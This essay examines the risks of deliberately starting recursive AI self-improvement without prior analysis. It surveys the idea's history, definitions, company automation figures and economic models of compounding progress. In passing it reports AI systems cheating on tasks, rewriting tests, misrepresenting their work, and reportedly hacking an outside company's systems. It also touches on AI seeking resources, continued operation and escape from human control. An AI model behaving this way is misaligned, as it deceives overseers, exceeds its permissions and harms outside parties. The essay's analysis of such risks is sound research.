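# Risks of deliberately building self-improving AI systems without prior analysis of their consequences

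## The idea of machines that build better machines, and the worry about it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system produces a better version of itself, the new version is also better at producing the next improvement, and the cycle repeats. Mathematicians described the possibility soon after the first electronic computers appeared, and for half a century it remained a subject for theorists and novelists. By 2026 several companies had made it a goal. Their plans have made an old worry more pressing, which is that a developer will deliberately start such a process without a prior analysis. A prior analysis is a reasoned assessment, finished before the process starts, of what it could lead to and what would make starting it acceptable.

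### What an AI system is and how people build one

Current AI systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces an answer or computer code. What the function does depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The idea of weights comes from artificial neural networks, which loosely imitate the brain. Barrat explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that every connection between two artificial neurons in such a network has a number for its strength.

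A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can look up any weight, but this rarely tells them why the model gave one answer and not another. Barrat, like many writers, calls such networks black boxes.

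A model by itself only responds to input. To make it act, developers surround it with ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a goal, passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, feeds the results back in, keeps notes, and repeats the process until the job is done. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four parts of an agent that someone, or the agent itself, could improve: the instructions in the prompt, the stored memories and skills, the weights, and the scaffold's code.

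AI research aims to make each new system better than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, divide its results into hardware, meaning more and better chips, and software, meaning better data, algorithms, code and ways of running the research itself. On the software side, a researcher has an idea, codes it, tries it on a small model, and uses the result to decide whether to run a larger trial. Ideas that survive go into a full training run, which can take three months or more. Others then test the finished model for faults. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, while making better chips usually means waiting years for factories. AI research automation means AI systems taking over some or all of this work.

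In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train from scratch the largest language model it could in its current environment. He didn't tell it how, but it completed the whole job from that one request. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the system that built it. This did not surprise Conitzer, since a model's scale matters a great deal and an ordinary user gets little computing power. The system had built another AI system, but it had not improved itself. To do that, it would have to produce a more capable next version of itself, either as a modified copy or as a newly trained model.

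Training rewards whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developers had in mind. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might do so by rewriting the tests. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Milder forms are already familiar. Chan and colleagues write that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

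Whether this does damage depends a good deal on oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check and correct what an AI system does. Oversight includes reading an agent's code before running it, watching its activity, and stopping it midway. With good oversight, people can find and fix a misaligned system. Part of the worry about self-improvement is that a misaligned system might help build its successor while people check less and less of the work.

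### From speculation to company plans

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann puzzled over why machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complicated forms. According to Zhang and colleagues, he proposed that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines less complex than themselves, while those above that threshold can build machines that are equally or more complex. Above the threshold, the process could become explosive. He never defined complexity precisely, so the threshold remained a conjecture.

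In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon after the method began to work, and at some stage to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from 1951, in which Turing thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, humanity would feel greatly humbled.

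I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, made design central to the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected science to then advance faster than it ever had, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also recognised that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This would get around the machine's reluctance without making it less selfish.

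The most quoted version came three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion, a term that now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

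Barrat has a point when he complains that quotations of the passage tend to stop before the condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). The omission matters because, in the order of events Good had in mind, people build the machine first and then learn from it how to control it. If the machine is not docile, it will not give them those instructions, or they will have no grounds for trusting them.

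Good began the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a claim Barrat connects with Good's concern about nuclear weapons, war and pollution. Yet in the same paper Good conceded that nobody could foresee the result, and he declined to guess what principles the later machines would follow once machines were doing all the designing. He may not have held to his case for haste. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant of many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

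In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that Good had understood runaway self-improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

In 2001 the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more practical version of the idea, the "seed AI". A seed AI need not start out ultraintelligent, but it must be able to improve itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, this means improving its ability to make further improvements as well as its performance on tasks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the strictest version, a theoretical program called the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is beneficial.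 Engineers have since dropped the requirement for proof, and the self-modifying systems that Zhang and colleagues survey rely on test scores and statistical estimates instead.

Failed forecasts hurt the idea's credibility. Good first predicted 1978, then moved the date to 2000 in his 1965 paper, as Chalmers notes. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the great transition would come by 2021. Chalmers suspected that the subject's speculative flavour kept academics away. The missed dates are a good reason to distrust confident timetables, including present ones, but they do not show whether the mechanism could work.

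In the 2020s, systems appeared that could do parts of the work of building better machines. The companies that build the most capable models now aim to automate their own research, according to Chan and colleagues, and AI systems already write most of their code. Conitzer lists start-ups founded around the idea, including Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence".

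Some of the worry comes from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Chan and colleagues also warn of possible loss of control over AI systems. Their warning is harder to dismiss as the view of a departing employee or as company advertising, because the group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic alongside academics with no product to sell.

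Conitzer argues that people who discuss RSI lack even a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes, and that without one nobody is in a position to call it safe. He recalls that Stuart Russell, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, wrote that researchers had barely begun to analyse even simple decision-making systems, let alone machines able to design their successors. Conitzer doubts that much has improved since.

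### The argument in six premises

Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as a list of numbered premises so that critics could see which claim they had to deny to reject the conclusion, and what denying it would entail. He added that superintelligence would follow unless something intervened, such as a disaster, a lack of desire to build it, or deliberate prevention. Human choice therefore entered his argument only as a possible obstacle, whereas it is the subject of the case against starting RSI without prior analysis.

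1. Developers can build AI systems that improve their successors. The claim covers systems that do this with human help as well as systems that work alone, and people disagree about how much of either exists or soon will.

2. The improvements could compound. Each version would have to make the next improvement easier or quicker to find, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding one. Economists and AI researchers have built growth models of this contest, and the models do not agree.

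3. Analysis before the start could reveal dangers that people would otherwise find too late. It would have to reveal something, and early enough to act on. Sceptics doubt that anyone can analyse systems that do not yet exist.

4. The possible harms are grave. Proposed harms range from faults that pass unnoticed into later versions to a permanent loss of human control. Critics dispute both how likely the worst of them are and whether self-improvement adds much to the dangers of AI in general.

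5. Developers have reasons to start without the analysis. Competition is the obvious one. Whether it really leaves a company or a country better off for going first is less obvious.

6. Present checks do not make up for the missing analysis. The checks include laws, the companies' own safety policies and reviews by outsiders. Their defenders think that they already do much of the work, or could with modest changes.

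The conclusion is that starting the process without prior analysis takes an unjustified risk.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If improvements do not compound, the argument loses its most dramatic scenario, but a single altered successor could still do harm. If prior analysis cannot reveal anything, the argument fails as it stands, and anyone who still fears the harms would have to argue against building such systems at all. If developers have no reason to skip the analysis, skipping it would still be dangerous, but nobody is likely to do so.

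The word "unjustified" also involves a value judgement, which no measurement of AI progress can settle. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so a delay would do much of its harm to people who are ill now. A bad start would harm a great many people whom no developer has consulted. The argument assumes that a developer may not impose a grave risk on others when it could first have made an assessment that might have exposed or reduced that risk. Most people accept something like this for new drugs and nuclear reactors. How far it applies to self-improving AI depends on how much such an assessment could find out and how long it would take.

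## What counts as self-improvement

A developer that wants to analyse RSI before starting it must first settle which systems the term covers, and people who worry about RSI disagree on this. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group set out to list the conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense, but soon realised that it had to be clearer about what it meant by RSI. One possibility was a process in which AI systems do some of the steps of building the next model and people do the rest, much faster than before. Conitzer thinks this already happens. If so, and if it counts as RSI, it is too late to analyse RSI before it starts. Another possibility was an AI system that does all the work while people only supply hardware or approve its proposals.

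### How long a change lasts, what may change, and who runs the loop

The term "self-improvement" is ambiguous partly because it covers properties that a system can have separately. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three of them.

Persistence is how long a change's effects last, whether until the end of one task, into later sessions, or into later versions of the system. Mutable scope is what the system may change. A system with narrow scope can revise only its answers. One with wider scope can alter its stored notes and tools, or its weights, and one with the widest scope can alter the evaluator (the test, score or judge used to decide which changes to keep) and the procedure that proposes changes. Loop closure is how much of the cycle runs without people, from setting tasks and getting feedback to choosing a change and putting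 it into effect.

A system can rank high on one of the three dimensions and low on another, and none of them measures intelligence. A chatbot may solve a very hard problem but retain nothing from it after the conversation ends. A crude program that rewrites its own search rules overnight, unattended, ranks higher than the chatbot on all three, even though it may never become good at anything.

Gong and colleagues use the dimensions to distinguish local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development. In local improvement, a system does better within one task but retains nothing afterwards. In persistent adaptation, the change carries over into later work. In recursive development, the system changes the procedure that generates, tests or accepts later changes. Many current systems adapt persistently but do not change the update procedure that people wrote for them.

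A self-improving system produces output that lastingly improves its own abilities or those of its successor. Local improvement does not meet this definition. Persistent adaptation meets it only when abilities rise, since a system can also retain changes that make it worse. Only recursive development can amount to recursive self-improvement (RSI), and only if the altered procedure then finds better improvements than the old one would have, or finds them sooner.

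### When improvement becomes recursive

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, express the idea in two equations. In simplified form, with a prime marking the version that goes into the next round, they are:

h′ = A(B, h, E)

(B′, U′) = U(B, h′, F)

The letter h stands for the system's way of doing its tasks, including its model, prompts, memory and tools. B stands for the choices that govern how it learns, such as the rule for picking training examples. A is the learning process, E is new experience, and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. U is the procedure that revises B. In ordinary machine learning, people choose B in advance and only the first equation applies. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the second equation also applies, and U appears on both sides of it because the procedure revises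 itself as well as B.

Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting changes to programs without testing them. The agent could alter h by adding "run the tests first" to its standing instructions. It could instead alter B by changing the rule that selects its training examples, so that it learns from more cases where missed tests were corrected. That change would affect every later round of training.

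Or the agent could change how it arrives at such rules. Instead of counting its failures and proposing a single new rule, it would search among several candidates. This changes U and is the only one of the three remedies that is recursive. The task, the outside acceptance test and the budget stay the same throughout the example, so the agent cannot look better merely by easing the test or spending more.

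Many established methods fall just short of this. Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses a program to search for good learning settings, but people wrote the search rule and it never changes. Promptbreeder, which evolves prompts together with the instructions for mutating them, goes a little further, but a fixed rule still governs how those instructions may change.

Pu and colleagues define RSI partly by its aim, which is sustained gains in performance. That aim isn't enough to support an argument about danger, because a system could revise its procedure a hundred times and end up with a worse one. To establish that a revision helped, they want a controlled comparison in which one version of the system continues with the new procedure and another with the old one, on equal budgets. An outside test then compares the improvements each version goes on to make. The test has to be external because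 a system that can revise its own evaluator may raise its scores just by changing what the evaluator measures.

Inside a company, U consists of researchers, their tools and, increasingly, the AI models that write and run the experiments. When a newly trained model takes over the old one's research, U has changed, even if nobody has edited anything called an updater. The definition covers this case because Pu and colleagues classify a component by the job it does.

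Other definitions usually depend on whether the loop can run without people. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the learning loop run without continuing human supervision once started, and that each round build on earlier results. It does not require the procedure to change. Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. By that standard, the company could say that it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement.

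A definition that requires full autonomy excludes a process that compounds rapidly while somebody clicks to approve each round. It also includes an unattended training run whose product is no better at research than its predecessor. Pu and colleagues accept that human approval may remain part of RSI. This seems the better choice for assessing the danger, because approval protects people only to the extent that the approver understands what is going on. Conitzer worries that people might lose that understanding and still let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

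### Hard cases

A language model that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one has improved the answer. Yang and colleagues call this inference refinement and point out that it doesn't have to change the model's weights. After the conversation, the model is as good as it was before. But if the developer trains the next model on the improved answers, the same behaviour becomes the first step of a lasting change.

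The second case is an agent that stores a skill. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that hit the same obstacle and find the same workaround, but only one saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later work. If the skill helps, that agent has improved itself modestly, but its rule for deciding which skills to save is unchanged. The distinction is less clear when an agent stores a better method of writing and testing skills, because it has then changed how it will acquire the next ones.

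AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search in which language models propose changes to algorithms and code, and an automatic test scores the results. Suppose AlphaEvolve finds a way to speed up the code that trains Google's language models. The change would last and would affect the next generation of the kind of model AlphaEvolve relies on. But faster training by itself produces the same model for less money. The next model becomes more capable only if Google spends the savings on more training or experiments.

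Even then, AlphaEvolve would search in the same way. In the notation of Pu and colleagues, B would have changed but U would not. The process becomes recursive when AlphaEvolve uses the stronger model to generate proposals and that model finds speed-ups the old one would have missed. Gong and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that AlphaEvolve and similar systems revise the improvement process only when they modify the procedures that govern later updates.

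Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 is an automated research pipeline that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, three of its manuscripts went through double-blind review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. This is AI research automation without self-improvement, because the output was a document and the pipeline stayed the same. It would meet the definition of self-improvement only if someone applied a finding to the pipeline or to the model behind it.

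The acceptance is also weak evidence of research ability. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Conitzer asked an AI system, in a single prompt, to make a small language model. The system did all the work but was no different afterwards, which shows that closing the loop proves little by itself. He adds that because scale matters so much, a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for a system to train a model larger and more powerful than itself.

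The remaining case is a company in which AI writes most of the code while people choose the research. The changes are lasting and wide in scope, since they can affect the next model's data, code and training methods. The staff and their models together form a self-improving system with a good deal of human help. The system is also recursive if each new model makes the next improvement easier to find.

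In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held on this subject in July 2025. They found that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed a person. Some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets.

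AI models have been taking over a larger share of their own development with each new release, which older tools such as spreadsheets do not do. The comparison with older tools still has some merit, because programmers have long used compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) to write better compilers without setting off runaway improvement, though people still did the designing.

### Three routes, and the meaning of "deliberately"

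The most direct route to RSI is to design a system for the purpose. The Gödel machine is one example. Another is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps the versions that score well. Hyperagents, a more recent system, has a "meta-agent" that can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own method of improvement. It is clear when the process starts in such systems, because somebody has to run the program.

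Gradual automation has no such moment. A company hands over the coding, then the running of experiments, then perhaps the choice of which experiments to run, and at some point the work no longer has to wait for people. This can happen without anyone ever writing a self-improving program. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for the whole range, from any use of AI that speeds up AI research to a process that AI systems drive entirely. The broad term suits gradual automation because no obvious line separates its stages.

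A system could also try to improve itself without being asked, if greater ability would help it reach some other goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the related point that extra resources and continued operation could become useful to a system as means to an end. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints.

"Deliberately" covers developers that set out to build a self-improving system and those that extend automation step by step, knowing that this leads to one. They need not want an intelligence explosion or believe in one. The word does not cover a system that modifies itself against its developer's wishes, even if the developer deliberately gave it the access it needed to do so.

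There is little doubt that several companies are pursuing self-improvement deliberately, because they have announced their goals. Clark collected some of these statements in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. OpenAI wanted an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026, and the start-up Mirendil describes its goal as "building systems that excel at AI R&D". Google DeepMind was more guarded and said only that people should automate alignment research, the work of keeping AI systems to their intended aims, when feasible. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, counts Anthropic among several companies focusing on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

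Gradual automation, however, makes it hard to say what "before the start" means. If the start is the day the last person leaves the loop, an analysis finished the day before would count as prior but come far too late to be of much use. It makes more sense to treat each decision to hand over another part of the loop as a separate start. Some of these decisions matter more than others. Letting a system fix bugs in the training code changes less than letting it choose the research, revise the evaluator or deploy its successor without human review.

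### How far practice has come

Most published measurements concern loop closure, and most come from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

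The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company acknowledges this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

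IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its own internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings. Anthropic's own model, Claude, then investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

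The share of the work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A moderate grading error would not erase a jump that large, but the exact figure is less reliable. It also doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress, because the work Claude leads might be the part that matters least. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, adds that Anthropic intends the measurements to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement. They can show how much of the loop Claude runs, but not whether its work on one model makes the next model a better researcher.

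OpenAI's deadline for its research intern fell in the same month. Ghaffary reports that in an early September post, the company gave updates on its pursuit of automated research and said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a start-up. Toner and colleagues report that OpenAI's longer-term goal is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

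Another of Anthropic's measurements is more directly relevant to recursion. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world training gains, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Even so, successive models have become far better at this one kind of improvement work.

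The exercise does not show what caused the gain, most of which may come from human ideas and larger training runs. To demonstrate recursion, Anthropic would have to show that Claude's earlier work on its successors contributed to the gain. The cleanest way would be to build a second successor without Claude's help and compare the two, but this would be very expensive and have no commercial purpose.

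In all these cases people set the goal. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

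Kirgis and colleagues studied what happens when an agent has no score to improve. They obtained the research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional compute credits and full internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

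They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the one on tables a 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical bug. This surprised the research team, since nine of the eleven members who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

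The agents lacked judgement. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

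Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, had answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-authored the study. These are real weaknesses, though only a strong bias would lead them to give a good paper a 1. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. The results may date quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

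The company figures and the rejected papers are compatible. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment and fixing what breaks, and scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas should get computing power. AI systems now do a lot of the engineering but much less of the science.

How much this holds them back is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. Anthropic thinks it depends mostly on raising scores. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If Anthropic is right, AI systems with poor scientific judgement could still drive much of the development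 of their successors. Otherwise, the pace will continue to depend on the people who choose what to try.

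## Whether improvements would compound

Handing AI research over to AI systems would at first speed it up by adding researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. That computing power could generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, but the result could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the number of tokens needed for a day's work is off by a factor of ten.

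The estimate assumes that models as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's models, but the first ones may cost far more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that an early system would have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million such systems would do the work of a few thousand people.

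A larger workforce is a one-off gain. Improvements compound only if each one brings the next one sooner, but the next one is usually harder to find.

### More researchers against harder problems

Forethought, a research organisation, uses a toy example to compare how fast the AI workforce grows with how fast improvements get harder to find. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

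Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite progress.

The two examples differ in whether each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as much work as the last. The returns to research effort, r, measure this as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so a workforce that has also doubled completes it in the same time. In the first example r is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7.

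Economists write the same contest as an equation. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the usual version from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is lower, they produce less than twice as much because they duplicate or hinder each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

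The exponent β describes fishing out, the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, the percentage growth rate of A falls. Human researchers have kept up a steady pace in many fields only because their numbers have kept growing.

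AI changes what L is. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power that runs AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then

L = C · A

and putting this into Jones's formula gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now adds λ to the exponent by enlarging the workforce for the next improvement, and subtracts β by using up easy ideas. If C stays fixed, growth speeds up when λ is larger than β.

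Papers in this literature use r for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, which is the ratio λ/β. To avoid confusion, r here means the ratio, and p means Ord's exponent. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up. Their values can otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is 2 but p is only 1.25.

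A in this equation is efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally intelligent researchers. Ord points out that it therefore models a labour explosion and leaves out gains in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable as long as adding researchers of the same intelligence is enough to do all the work, which is disputed.

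### Improvement comes in rounds

When p is above 1, the equation implies that A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen to a real system. He takes the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

Ord also thinks the equation makes runaway growth look too easy, because it treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain went straight back into the research. In practice, developers design a change, train or modify a model, and only then put the new version to work. He puts the time this takes, called the generation time, at seconds for an agent that redesigns its own scaffold, months for a better way of training a model, and decades for a new chipmaking technology.

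If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gains are, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. For A to have a vertical asymptote, the time per round must fall towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

Ord proves that an asymptote appears if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and the gains add up without limit. The size of each gain matters little. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every round multiplies A by an enormous number. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year instead, the total time is finite, and a gain of just 1/n per round is enough for A to reach infinity.

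The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a simple example in 1985, which Ord retells. In it, computing speeds double every two years, and AI systems take over all the research that keeps them doubling. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

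Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to change what it makes. The first four doublings finish on schedule, after three years and nine months. The fifth takes another three months and finishes at the end of year 4. By then speed has risen 32-fold instead of infinitely, and it keeps rising 16-fold every year. Without the AI researchers, speed would have risen fourfold in those four years and by about 40% a year after that.

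Ord thinks it quite plausible that AI progress will follow a path like this. At first it is exponential at the pace of human research, then it accelerates as automation shortens the time between generations of AI. Once that time can fall no further, progress settles into a much steeper exponential, and finally it levels off near some ceiling. Chips, training data or the whole approach of using neural networks could each set that ceiling well below the limit of intelligence itself.

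Trends are therefore hard to interpret. Ord shows that a measure of AI ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in this pattern forever without an asymptote. Many people who saw those three months of growth would conclude that a runaway process had begun. More generally, whether a process will run away depends on its behavior over its whole course, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule it out.

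### What the estimates of r are worth

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the study's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Values in this range would mean that fully automated research speeds up.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly improvements would compound. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone is making training more efficient. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so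 a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is odd. In Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ cannot be more than 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much. The estimate may be this high because the data cannot separate the two exponents properly. The high λ does not change the result much, however. If λ is 1 and β is low enough to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

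Whether r is above 1 matters far more. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software, collected by Forethought, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most are above 1, but the chess estimate suggests that AI software can improve for decades with returns below 1.

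The estimates may also be too high. They come from a period when developers were getting much more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which improves large training runs a great deal but small ones only a little. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such ideas would help less.

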